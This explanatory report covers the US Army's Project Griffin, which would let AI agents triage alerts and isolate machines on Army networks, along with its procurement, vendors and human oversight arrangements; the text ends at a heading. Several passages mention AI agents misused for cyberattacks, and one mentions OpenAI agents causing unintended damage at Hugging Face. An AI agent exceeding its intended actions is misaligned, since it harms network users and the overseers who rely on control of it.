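# Project Griffin: the US Army's pilot of AI agents that defend its networks

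## What is Project Griffin?

Project Griffin is a United States Army pilot that aims to use AI agents to defend the Army's computer networks. An AI agent is software built around an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and can use other programs to act. The pilot is meant to produce a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. Sensors on the Army's networks send alerts when they detect a possible attack. The Army wants IRON to read these alerts, judge which attacks are real, and respond, for example by cutting an infected computer off from the network or blocking an intruder's traffic.

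The pilot is small and only a few months old. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber advisor to the Secretary of the Army, previewed it on 19 August 2026 at an AFCEA conference in Augusta, Georgia. He said the Army "may or may not come out with a pilot", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. The solicitation came out within about two days, and companies had until 27 August to send in short proposals. In late October the Army named two vendors, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, for an effort worth $2.6 million in total, as Harper (2026) reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*.

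As of early December 2026, there are no public results. The Army has not said how many alerts IRON has handled, how often it classified them correctly, or whether it has run on a live network. Outsiders know about IRON mostly from the solicitation, which lists what the Army wants to buy, and from officials' remarks about their hopes for it, neither of which is evidence that the system works.

Griffin is one of three parts of a programme called Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems, or ARDS (AFCEA spells it ARDIS). Another part builds on Panoptic Junction, an existing AI tool that spots threats. The Army would now like the tool to act on what it finds. The third part would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and of its vendors. Griffin is easy to confuse with ECHOTRIBBLE, a separate Army project that has drawn more attention. ECHOTRIBBLE would use agents mainly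 to attack adversaries' computers, according to contracting documents described in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). Griffin is defensive and acts on the Army's own network.

### AI or "SI", Defense or War

Official statements describe the pilot in two sets of terms, though the project itself did not change. In the August solicitation the Army asked for "Agentic Artificial Intelligence". On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in executive branch documents, as announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In October Pugh spoke of "SI-enabled" cyber defence and "agentic SI", where SI stands for super intelligence.

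Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that the order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. That broad legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Researchers usually keep the word "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that would surpass human abilities. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, explains that the new usage doesn't mark such a technical milestone or change existing AI regulations. So "agentic SI", in a statement about Griffin, means AI agents. Many federal web pages still mix the terms "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence".

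The Army's parent department also has two names. Trump rebranded the Department of Defense as the Department of War in 2025, but a formal change needs an act of Congress. The department's worldwide information network therefore appears as both the DODIN (Department of Defense Information Network) and the DoWIN.

### The network and the command that defends it

U.S. Cyber Command's *CYBER 101* (2022) defines the DODIN as all the classified and unclassified networks that the department uses for its daily business. The Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (DCDC), which directs the defence of the whole DODIN, divides it into 45 areas of operations. These belong to the armed services, the combatant commands and the department's agencies. IRON is to work only on the Army's portion.

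That portion alone serves more than 1.1 million users of Army 365, the Army's office software, along with about 200,000 users of a separate network for secret material and 20,000 mobile devices, according to the U.S. Army's *NETCOM showcases capabilities at TechNet Augusta 2026*. NETCOM, the Army Network Enterprise Technology Command, does much of the daily work of building and running this portion.

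NETCOM in turn belongs to US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), which will run IRON. The Army activated ARCYBER in 2010 as its component of US Cyber Command, the military's joint headquarters for operations in cyberspace. U.S. Cyber Command's *CYBER 101* (2022) put ARCYBER's strength at more than 16,500 soldiers, civilians and contractors, and listed its four tasks as running the Army's networks, defending them, conducting influence operations, and attacking adversaries by cyber and electronic means. Griffin concerns defense, but it also affects the running of the networks, because ARCYBER is supposed to keep working any computer that its defenders might wrongly disconnect.

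### One alert, handled by people

A security operations centre is the team of analysts who watch a network for attacks, or the room they work in. Most centres follow roughly the same sequence of steps to handle an alert. Suppose a clerk on an Army base opens an emailed document, and it quietly runs a command that fetches a file from an unfamiliar server.

The first detection comes from a sensor, in this case a program on the clerk's laptop that records which processes start and what they connect to. Other sensors watch traffic at the network's edges or record who logs in and from where. On laptops and servers (the "endpoints" of a network), the Army relies on commercial products. A federal market-research notice covered by GovCon Wire names Microsoft Defender for Endpoint and Elastic Defend. The sensor on the clerk's laptop compares its records with known attack patterns. A document that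 launches a hidden download matches one of them, so the sensor sends an alert with the name of the machine, the user, the time and a severity rating.

The alert joins a queue with alerts from many other sensors, and an analyst triages it, quickly deciding whether it deserves more work and how urgently. This is hard largely because of false positives, harmless events that look like attacks. Administrators also run hidden commands that fetch files from servers, often for good reasons such as installing an update. The analyst might check whether the clerk's office had maintenance scheduled that day, whether anyone has seen the server before, and whether other laptops have raised the same alert. If there is an innocent explanation, the analyst closes the alert. Here there is none, so the analyst passes it on.

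Investigation is slower. Somebody has to establish what the downloaded file did, whether it stole the clerk's password, and whether the intruder has already used that password to reach other machines. The evidence is spread across logs from different systems. The Army keeps such data on a platform named Gabriel Nimbus, which also uses machine learning to detect and report malicious activity, according to Morgan (2025), in *PM Defensive Cyber Operations Aligns with Continuous Transformation*. In the U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon*, Capt. Ryan Brown, who works on the platform for ARCYBER, said the difficulty was making sense of so much data quickly enough. ARCYBER has since added AI tools that let analysts query the data in ordinary language. Brown said soldiers using these tools spend less effort searching for threats and more effort judging threats already found. The article gives no measurements,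 so the size of this shift is unclear.

The analyst, or a colleague with the authority to do so, then responds by isolating the laptop from the network, blocking the unfamiliar server, resetting the clerk's password and recording all of it in a ticket. The decision is easy for one clerk's laptop, since a mistake would lose only an afternoon's work. It would be much harder if the suspicious machine were a server that a unit in the field depended on, because disconnecting it could do the unit as much harm as the intruder intended.

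IRON is meant to cover most of this sequence, from when the alert arrives to the response and the ticket. The AI tools on Gabriel Nimbus help an analyst, who still decides what to do.

### Scripts and agents

Security teams have long automated their responses with scripts, often called "playbooks", that run when a given kind of alert comes in. A playbook for the clerk's laptop might check that the alert is high-severity and that the machine is a laptop, not a server, then isolate it, open a ticket and notify the analyst on duty. A person chooses every step in advance, and the same input always produces the same result, so a team can test the script before using it and explain afterwards exactly why it acted as it did.

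A script covers only what its author foresaw. The playbook above would isolate the laptop of an administrator doing authorised maintenance, because it has no rule for maintenance. It would also do nothing about an attack that a sensor had rated as medium. Each exception needs another rule, and someone has to keep all the rules up to date as the network changes.

An agent starts with a goal and a set of tools, and its AI model picks each step after reading the result of the last. Given the same alert, it might first look up the server's address. If it found nothing, it might search the logs for other machines that had contacted the server, find two, and check whether the same account had logged in to both. The human analyst works in much the same way, which is why agents look promising for alerts that no playbook fits. But no one writes the steps down beforehand, and the agent may take different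 ones the next time. Testers have to run it on many cases and count its errors, and even a good score leaves some doubt about cases they didn't try.

The two approaches can also be combined, with an agent investigating and a fixed script carrying out what the agent decides. IRON looks likely to combine them this way. The Army wants it to judge alerts in context, but the commands it can issue fall under seven functions for now, from temporary firewall blocks to patching, according to the solicitation as reported in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*.

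In some places, AI agents may replace manual work rather than earlier automation. US Cyber Command uses a system called Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON) to order networks across the department to raise or lower their level of protection. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (Xie et al., 2025) describes the system's implementation as "largely manual, inconsistent, and error-prone" and presents a prototype to automate it. The comparison with agents is loose, because changing the protection level of a whole network is a different job from answering a single alert.

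### Zero trust and the tools that enforce it

The Army wants IRON to operate under a zero trust model, a security design that assumes the network is already compromised and checks every request. Older designs focused mainly on securing the network's boundary. A user who had got past the firewall and logged in could reach a lot without further checks, and so could an intruder with a stolen password. Under zero trust, each time a clerk requests a file, the system checks that the user really is the clerk, that the laptop is up to date, and that a clerk needs the file. A military example is the department's Comply-to-Connect framework, which lets a device onto the network only if it is authorised and meets the security rules.

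In such a design, it helps to have one component decide whether to allow a request and another enforce the decision. The second, called a policy enforcement point (PEP), is an existing security tool that can, for example, block a connection or isolate a computer. A firewall or the software that manages a laptop can be a PEP, and the solicitation mentions Microsoft Defender and a product named Tychon.

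IRON would make the decisions. The Army's solicitation, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, describes it as a "core decision-making context filter" that acts through established PEPs. The Army would not need to install a new mechanism on every computer, since analysts already use tools that can isolate a laptop. The change would be in who or what gives the order. Under a strict reading of zero trust, IRON's commands would also need checking, like those from any other source.

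### In, on and out of the loop

Three standard terms describe how much freedom such a system has to act without human approval or supervision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. For example, the system recommends isolating the clerk's laptop, and the laptop stays connected until an analyst agrees. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person watching it intervenes. It isolates the laptop unprompted, and an analyst who spots a mistake halts or reverses the action. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without supervision. It isolates the laptop at three in the morning, and the staff find out from the log when they come in.

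The line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is not always clear. A person who is nominally on the loop but faces hundreds of actions a minute cannot really watch them, and so is effectively out of the loop.

The Army's solicitation calls IRON "autonomous", but that word alone doesn't settle which arrangement the Army has in mind. Pugh was more cautious in August, when he described agents responding together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously". Yet the Army also requires a switch that can stop pending autonomous actions within seconds, which is most useful if some actions will go ahead without anyone approving them first.

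ARCYBER already has other agents working on the Army's network. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that all of their work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop", and the agents check in with their human team daily (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes operators who check an agent's work and retrain it before moving on to the next task. Daily check-ins and reviews after a task are looser than approval before every action, so officials may be using "in the loop" for some arrangements that are "on the loop" under the strict definition.

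## Why does the Army want defences that act faster than its analysts?

The Army wants IRON because attackers now use AI to find weaknesses and break in faster than they used to, and Army sensors produce more data than analysts can work through. While an alert waits for an analyst, an intruder can steal passwords and move to other machines. Officials conclude that software should carry out at least some defensive actions itself. Pugh said in August that the Army will be at a "disadvantage" if it doesn't answer its adversaries' use of AI, DefenseScoop reported.

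These claims need to be checked separately, because one can be true without the others. Attackers may have become faster while good analysts are still fast enough, or analysts may be overwhelmed for reasons that a faster response would not fix.

### Two exercises with industry

The Army developed its argument partly in meetings with technology companies. In September 2025 Dan Driscoll, the Secretary of the Army, brought together about 15 chief executives for a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined situation. Their companies had a combined value of more than $15 trillion, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The exercise led to Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence), which set out to supply AI models to troops in the field, automate the Army's planning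 and budgeting with agents, and manage supply chains with AI, but did not include cyber defence.

A second exercise, AI TTX 2.0, covered that subject at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Pugh's office hosted the half-day exercise, which the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, designed and helped to moderate. Executives from 14 companies took part. (AFCEA quotes Pugh giving that number, though DefenseScoop later reported 15.) Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* names 12 of them, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The other two asked to stay anonymous.

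In the scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyber war against US military networks. The adversary uses AI to launch "salvo after salvo" of attacks, Pugh said, and the attacks keep adapting to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders can follow. The Army asked the executives which existing tools would help, and what to do about a network that mixes modern equipment with very old systems. Each executive made suggestions and then took questions from officers and officials, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The group also discussed how to lure and mislead an attacker's AI agents, and which processes the Army might eventually automate completely.

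The exercise didn't simulate the attacks step by step, so it couldn't measure how long Army analysts would take to respond, or how often an agent would have stopped an attack that they missed. It also couldn't test whether attackers outpace people, because the designers had written that into the scenario. Many of the participants sell AI or security tools, and one of them, Amazon Web Services, is now a Griffin vendor. Their support for AI agents would therefore be weak evidence that the Army needs the agents, though their advice may still be good.

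The exercise seems to have been useful mainly for finding out what the Army hadn't decided. Eubank, the head of ARCYBER, listed 19 points to work on, none of which was a product. He said the biggest was deciding how much risk ARCYBER should accept from agents. Pugh suggested that it might accept more in a conflict than in peacetime.

### From about 20 ideas to three projects

After the April exercise, Pugh's office identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to the three lines of effort that make up ARDS. Officials have not published the full list or explained how they chose. Pugh described the results at the August conference in Augusta.

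Griffin would connect detection to response because, as Pugh told reporters after the exercise, the Army was "fantastic at leveraging AI for detection" but lacked software that could also act to stop a breach.

The work on Panoptic Junction has a similar aim, and the Army also wants to use it to explore "agentic deception agents". Deception in cyber defence usually means planting decoys, such as a fake server or a password that opens nothing. Legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy, so anyone who does is probably an intruder, and the intruder loses time on it. Decoys might work particularly well against an AI agent that tries every path it finds, although the Army has offered no evidence of this.

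The remaining line of effort is about "purple teams". In security testing, a red team plays the attacker and a blue team defends. A purple team combines the two roles so that defenders can learn from each attack and fix the weakness it exploited. The Army wants agents to do some of this work, testing both its own network and its vendors' security. Vendors matter because an intruder who gets into their systems may be able to reach the Army through them. Unlike Griffin, this work would find weaknesses before an attack, so ARDS as a whole covers more than faster reactions.

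The Army hoped to start piloting promising tools within 30 to 90 days of the exercise, but Griffin took longer. The Army published the solicitation nearly four months after the exercise and announced the vendors two months later. Eubank said at the exercise that the Army had to tell apart "human speed, machine speed and organizational speed". IRON might shorten how long an alert waits for an analyst, but it wouldn't speed up purchasing or decisions about who may do what.

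### How much faster attackers have become

The evidence that attackers use AI is now strong. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers succeeded against only a few targets, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

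Less skilled groups have since gained similar abilities. Another Anthropic report described a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. AI has removed state hackers' advantage in skill, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026).

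AI also seems to increase the number of attacks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* cites a Bloomberg report from August 2026 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Taiwanese researchers found that these groups mostly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is cheap to run and less likely than its rivals to refuse malicious requests. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded.

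DefenseScoop's article on Griffin links to a federal advisory of 19 August 2026, AA26-231A, for its claim that hackers increasingly use AI. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, explains that unidentified attackers had used AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens S7 controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and other machinery. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools and used internet scanning services to find exposed controllers. Jones (2026), in *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn*, lists energy and water among the target industries. The agencies called the threat active, but they described scouting and tool-building. The advisory therefore shows that AI helps attackers prepare, but not how fast they move once inside a network.

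The attacks of autumn 2026 are better evidence for the Army. On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect US civilian agencies and infrastructure, published an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", packages such as ARTEX and Cairn in which AI agents carry out stages of an attack. A user describes a goal in words, and the agents turn it into commands with little further human help. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported "numerous" incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA declined to tell reporters how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way.

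The FBI then warned on 5 December that such campaigns had been under way since at least October. It named no victims or culprits, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI said the agents make decisions faster than people, quickly alter failed requests, and go straight on to new login details.

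Actual timings are scarcer. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that Canadian officials handled incidents in which attackers took less than three hours to get from choosing a target to holding privileged access to its cloud systems. These may be the most striking cases rather than typical ones. The three hours also include the time before any sensor could have noticed the attackers, so defenders had even less time to react, perhaps much less.

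A more common measure is "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The security company CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intrusions in 2024 at 48 minutes, and the fastest at 51 seconds. AI has probably shortened the average since then, but even in 2024 some intruders were too fast for a human analyst.

Most of the known victims of the new frameworks are civilian. Greig lists the Defense Department among the many agencies that disclosed breaches this autumn, but doesn't attribute its breach to AI. Still, there is little reason to think attackers would spare the military. Microsoft has found evidence that Chinese state-backed groups now use ARTEX. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, also pointed to the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents did damage that nobody intended.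 He said the Army was trying to get ahead of people who would do such damage on purpose.

### Can analysts keep up?

The claim that analysts are overloaded is harder to check because officials, in making their case, have not said how many alerts the Army's analysts receive, how long an alert usually waits, or how many go unopened.

CISA sent red teams against two organisations at the same time, using similar methods, and published the results in August 2026. One target, which provided government services, detected nothing. Normal business activity had set off thousands of false positives, many rated more severe than the alerts that the red team caused, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). The intruders read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them. The Army worries about attacks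 like this, where the evidence exists but people can't find it among everything else.

The other target, a water and wastewater organisation, did far better. Its analysts spotted each malicious program delivered by the first phishing emails as it ran, and isolated the affected workstations within 2 to 20 minutes. This cut the red team's connection before the intrusion could spread. People can therefore respond in minutes, at least when they recognise an attack and have the authority to stop it.

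CISA attributed the difference to people and processes. The government services organisation had several security operations centres that couldn't see each other's data. Its analysts had no procedure for passing on a suspicious case and little authority to act. They dismissed one genuine alert as a false positive because they couldn't work out who owned the server. An agent could search for the owner faster, but it would also fail if no record existed. An agent with permission to isolate a machine would act sooner than an analyst who has to ask, but the organisation could have given its analysts that permission without buying any AI.

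We can't infer from two civilian organisations how the Army would have fared. If Pugh is right that the Army's detection is already "fantastic", the delay lies mainly between detection and action, and faster responses should help a lot. If its analysts are more like those who noticed nothing, IRON will help only if it can recognise the attacks they miss, because acting within seconds on the wrong alerts would be no improvement.

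### What a few minutes are worth

The water organisation's success supports the Army's remaining claim, that delay helps intruders. Isolating a machine early stopped the attack from spreading, and a response the next morning probably would not have. A delay of 2 to 20 minutes is short enough to stop an intruder who takes 48 minutes to spread, the average CrowdStrike reports, but too long to stop one who spreads in under a minute. If an alert waits overnight, even a slow intruder has plenty of time. Automation should therefore help most at night, when many alerts arrive at once, and against the fastest attackers.

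The FBI similarly recommends automating the first defensive steps, such as cancelling stolen logins and cutting compromised machines off from the network, and leaving staff review until later, Constantin reports. CISA's alert, published five days earlier, was more conservative. It recommended that organisations designate people who may carry out containment steps approved and tested in advance.

Neither recommendation requires an AI agent, since an ordinary playbook can isolate a laptop within seconds of a severe alert. The need for speed is a reason to automate in general. The reason to use agents in particular is that, when no playbook fits an alert, an agent with good enough judgement might handle it faster than an analyst.

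### Patching, passwords and missed attacks

The main objection to the Army's argument is that many breaches start with weaknesses that the victims could have removed beforehand. An agent that tries a known flaw on a patched server will fail, however fast it is. CISA's November alert supports this objection. The agency wrote that the new frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques that attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that authorities in Switzerland, Italy and Germany have also described familiar attacks that now move faster. CISA's advice therefore starts with old remedies: connecting fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates promptly, using login methods that resist phishing, and giving each account only the access it needs.

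The rest of CISA's test shows that a quick response can do little about such weaknesses. After the water organisation had removed the red team, staff cooperating with CISA deliberately ran the team's program on one machine so that the test could continue. The team then found the password of a powerful account in a readable configuration file and used it to take control of the domain, the central system that manages the organisation's accounts and logins. A single missed alert could therefore have led to the same result at the organisation with the fast analysts as at the one that detected nothing. A simpler measure, blocking outgoing internet traffic, worked better. It was already in place on a computer at the edge of the industrial control network, and it stopped the team from connecting to the outside without anyone having to react.

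Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who is directly responsible for military networks as commander of DCDC, made a similar criticism in September. He said that for three decades the military had "postponed and deferred" the maintenance of its systems, which it would never do with a tank or an aircraft. He wants it to stop delaying patches and operating system upgrades (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*).

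The Army replies that better maintenance is no longer enough. Eubank said after the April exercise that in a world of AI agents, "to tell somebody to 'patch faster' is just unrealistic", because attackers' tools find and exploit flaws faster than people can fix them. The argument is most convincing for zero-days, flaws that have no patch yet. Stanton said the number of zero-days had grown tenfold. He also warned that AI lets attackers chain together several flaws that each look insignificant. Defenders who patch only critical flaws, as they often had to in the past, may leave such a chain open. The FBI has seen attackers chain together small configuration mistakes until they gained administrator control.

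Eubank's reply is much weaker on passwords. The red team got into the government services organisation through a web application that still had its default login details, and later used cloud access keys that never expired. Defenders can fix both problems before an attack begins, without waiting for a software maker. The Army may be able to automate some of this work. Patching is among the functions planned for IRON, and the agentic purple teams could search for forgotten passwords and exposed systems. Against the kind of breach that CISA demonstrated, those parts of ARDS could matter more than a faster response.

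"Static defenses will not work" against AI-enabled attacks, Stanton said, and the military has to automate cyber work. But he would not let an agent act on his network unless its operators understood what it was doing. He gave the example of an infantryman under fire who depends on a radio at the far end of the network. An agent that changes a setting and cuts the connection could do harm before anyone could notice the mistake. Stanton called that "an unacceptable risk" and suggested first testing agents' actions on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network.

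## Who is building IRON, and who will run it?

Two companies are building IRON: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and World Wide Technology (WWT), which combines other companies' technology into working systems. Task Force Secure, a team within ARCYBER, will run it. The Army has said little about what either company will deliver, though WWT has named a partner, Crogl, whose software investigates security alerts. Another ARCYBER team, Task Force Lexington, was building agents for the same network months before the Army chose AWS and WWT.

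### More than 100 submissions

When Pugh previewed the project on 19 August, he said he did not want the solicitation to be "open for months", AFCEA reported. Companies had about a week to respond. The Army Contracting Command at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, issued a "call for solutions" with a deadline of 27 August, according to Intelligence Community News.

A week was enough because companies only had to send a brief at first. DefenseScoop reported that the selection had three phases, with pitches in the second. *ARMY OPEN SOLICITATION (AOS)*, a summary on the tender-tracking site Sweetspot, lists the phases of another route under the same Army scheme as a solution brief, a live pitch and a solution proposal. Griffin probably followed much the same course as an Army purchase of counter-drone equipment described in *An Offeror's Legal Guide to Commercial Solutions Openings* (Burkhart,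 McAdams and Beard, 2026). In that purchase, each company first submits a brief of up to five pages covering the company, its concept and a rough price. If the Army sees merit in the brief, the company gives an oral presentation, perhaps with a demonstration. The remaining companies then write full proposals, with separate technical and price volumes.

Lawrence reported that Pugh said in October the Army had narrowed over 100 submissions to ten companies, then two. An earlier Army purchase of small attack drones under the same scheme drew 27 vendors, according to *Army Open Solicitation* (Lynch, 2025). Griffin attracted a lot of interest, but a brief takes little work to write, so the total doesn't show how many companies had a product that could do the job.

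The solicitation allowed the Army to limit the pitches to seven but did not require it to. The Army may have heard pitches from all ten companies, or it may have shortlisted the ten and invited fewer of them to pitch. No official has explained which.

By 12 October, 46 days after the deadline, the Army had made its choice. Pugh expected to name the winners that Friday, but the announcement came only in the week of 26 October. (ARCYBER's technology centre and a partner organisation also picked a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE on 8 October, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, reports, but that was a separate competition and the winner's name is still secret.)

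AWS attended the April exercise, so it heard the Army describe its problem well before the solicitation came out. Axios did not name WWT or Crogl among the participants. Unless they both attended without being named, a company didn't need to take part in the exercise to win a place in the pilot.

### How a prototype can become a product

Griffin began with a commercial solutions opening, in which the government describes a problem and companies propose ways to solve it. In an ordinary defence purchase, the government specifies the product or service it wants, and companies compete to supply it under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying things. Congress first authorised commercial solutions openings in 2016. Burkhart and colleagues write that the department used them sparingly until 2025, when Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a default way of buying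 software.

The Army ran the competition under its Army Open Solicitation, which it launched in May 2025. As Lynch explains, one route under this scheme is always open, so companies can submit ideas without waiting for the Army to ask. Griffin used the other route, the call for solutions, which is closer to a traditional tender because it has set requirements, evaluation criteria and a deadline. The Army specified what IRON must do, from reading alerts to carrying out responses, but let companies propose how.

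The always-open route has produced one contract within 16 days of the request for a proposal. Griffin took two months, but the Army had to sort through more than 100 submissions. Two months is still quick for defence procurement, where officials talk of months or years.

A commercial solutions opening can end in an ordinary contract or in an "other transaction". An other transaction falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation and gives companies more freedom to negotiate terms such as who owns the software and the data. The Army hasn't said which kind it signed for Griffin. Keith Linenberger, an area vice president at WWT, called his company's part a "prototype" in a LinkedIn post quoted by Harper, so the agreement is probably an other transaction for a prototype.

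The type of agreement matters mostly for what happens after the pilot. If the Army chose the participants in a prototype agreement competitively, and they complete the prototype successfully, it may give them a production contract without another competition. A $2.6 million pilot could therefore lead to a far larger purchase on which the other applicants could not bid. The law doesn't define "participants", and Burkhart and colleagues argue that subcontractors could qualify too. On that reading, Crogl might be eligible for a production contract, even though the Army selected WWT.

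The Army has published no measures of success for IRON. It could reasonably ask for a low rate of wrongly isolated machines, for responses within a certain number of seconds, or only for software that connects to its existing tools without breaking them. Connecting to those tools would be much easier than keeping wrongful isolations low. Without knowing the test, outsiders could not infer from a production contract that IRON makes good decisions.

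The Army also risks depending on the first vendors, because operators who build their daily work around one product find it hard to switch. The solicitation reduces this risk by requiring open standards for the interfaces through which programs exchange data and commands. With such interfaces, the Army could more easily replace one vendor's part and keep the rest.

### What AWS, WWT and Crogl bring

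Sok said in August that Griffin would include multiple solutions, so AWS and WWT may be supplying different parts of one system or building rival prototypes for the Army to compare. The announcement gave only a combined value of $2.6 million, so the split is unknown. If an engineer costs about $200,000 a year, that would pay for 13 engineers for one year, with nothing left for computing. Such a small sum fits Pugh's stated aim in April of adapting what industry already sells, and would hardly be enough to develop a large system from scratch.

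The Army has not described AWS's role, and the company did not immediately respond when Harper asked for comment. Its existing work offers some clues. AWS sells the Army cloud services under a contract that runs into 2028 and drew no other bidder, according to GovConWire. Under another contract, worth $114.5 million, it provides computing and storage for 32 existing applications and customers at Impact Level 6, the department's security standard for cloud services that hold secret information. AWS also won a $7.2 million order in September 2024 to supply cloud computing for a zero trust pilot, according to a federal award notice, *Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud computing capabilities* (2024). AWS would be an obvious choice to host IRON, but it could also be supplying access to AI models or tools for building agents, since it sells both.

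Linenberger wrote that WWT and Crogl would deliver "API- and MCP-based integrations" that connect AI agents with the tools and data that cyber teams use. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that lets one program use another. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, so developers don't have to design a new kind of connection for every pairing. An agent with these integrations could look up a user's recent logins in one system and then open a ticket in another. Linenberger added that the work resembles what WWT is doing for the Air Force.

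This is WWT's usual business. In *From Idea to Outcome*, an admiring profile that WWT republished, Boyle puts its workforce at over 12,000 and quotes its head of cyber security, who describes it as an adviser that helps customers "stitch it all together". WWT also has an AI Proving Ground, where companies can test AI systems before they use them. In March, WWT and CrowdStrike opened a laboratory there for securing AI, according to their announcement (CrowdStrike, 2026). The laboratory would be a natural place to test parts of IRON, but nobody has said that Griffin uses it. The Army could also use ARCYBER's internal testing lab, where ARCYBER planned in April to pilot new AI tools.

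Outsiders can examine Crogl's software more closely than any other part of the project, because the company sells it to anyone. In a product description on AWS's online marketplace, Crogl says that when an alert arrives, the software gathers information about the computer and the user, finds out which program started which, and checks the login records. It then searches older data and reads any relevant published warning about the threat. It writes down every query and result, and records its work in the customer's ticketing system. An analyst can read the reasoning, redirect the investigation, and decide what to do.

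Crogl can query each data source in its original format. Many security products require customers to convert all their data to a common format first, which is a lot of work on a network as old and mixed as the Army's. The software also runs on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. When Crogl announced its "knowledge engine" in March 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the engine learns an organisation's security processes and data, and that customers manage it themselves. These features suit a military customer, and the detailed records would provide part of the audit trail that the Army wants.

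Crogl says that an unnamed defence organisation uses the software on 60,000 alerts a month, with an effect equal to six full-time analysts. Six people each working 160 hours a month would have about one minute per alert. The software may therefore be saving the organisation mostly quick triage, or most of the alerts may be ones that no one would otherwise have opened. Crogl gives no error rate, so these figures don't show how well the software handles the alerts.

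Crogl's product, as the company describes it, also does less than the Army asked for. IRON must be able to isolate a computer or block traffic itself. The paid version of Crogl's software offers "autonomous investigation", but the company says "the analyst makes the call". Turning a finding into a command will require either another component, which WWT could build into the integrations or AWS could supply, or an extension of Crogl's software for the Army.

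We also don't know which AI model will make the judgements. Crogl's customers choose and host their own model, so we can't infer it from the company's involvement. A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes but might cost more to run, and the Army may not be able to use every commercial model on a secret network. Until the Army names the model, published tests of AI models on security work can give only a rough idea of how IRON might perform.

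### Who buys IRON and who operates it

Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, is Griffin's most visible advocate. He advises the Secretary of the Army and the Army's chief of staff on cyber readiness, budgets, capabilities and strategy. His office chose Griffin as a project, but he does not manage the purchase or command the people who will use the system.

Col. David Bergmann, the project manager for cyber warfare, is responsible for the purchase. Sok's office, which handles defensive products, reports to Bergmann's. Both belong to the part of the Army that buys equipment for intelligence and electronic warfare. The Contracting Command ran the solicitation on their behalf.

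ARCYBER will then operate IRON through Task Force Secure. Lawrence reported that, in October, Eubank said a lieutenant colonel leads the task force. Officials have disclosed almost nothing else about it, and have not said how many people it has or whether its members will work alongside the vendors' engineers during the pilot.

Armies commonly separate buyers from users in this way, but the separation could make a mistake by IRON harder to trace. If the system isolates a server that a unit in the field needs, the cause might be a flaw in a vendor's software, a requirement that Bergmann's office wrote badly, or a setting that Task Force Secure chose. The task force would have to deal with the consequences first, but it might not have the power to correct the cause. The arrangement for Panoptic Junction, the threat-spotting tool in another part of ARDS, seems simpler. Al Mollenkopf, the science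 adviser to ARCYBER's commander, leads that project, so its leader works in the command that uses the tool.

### The agents ARCYBER builds itself

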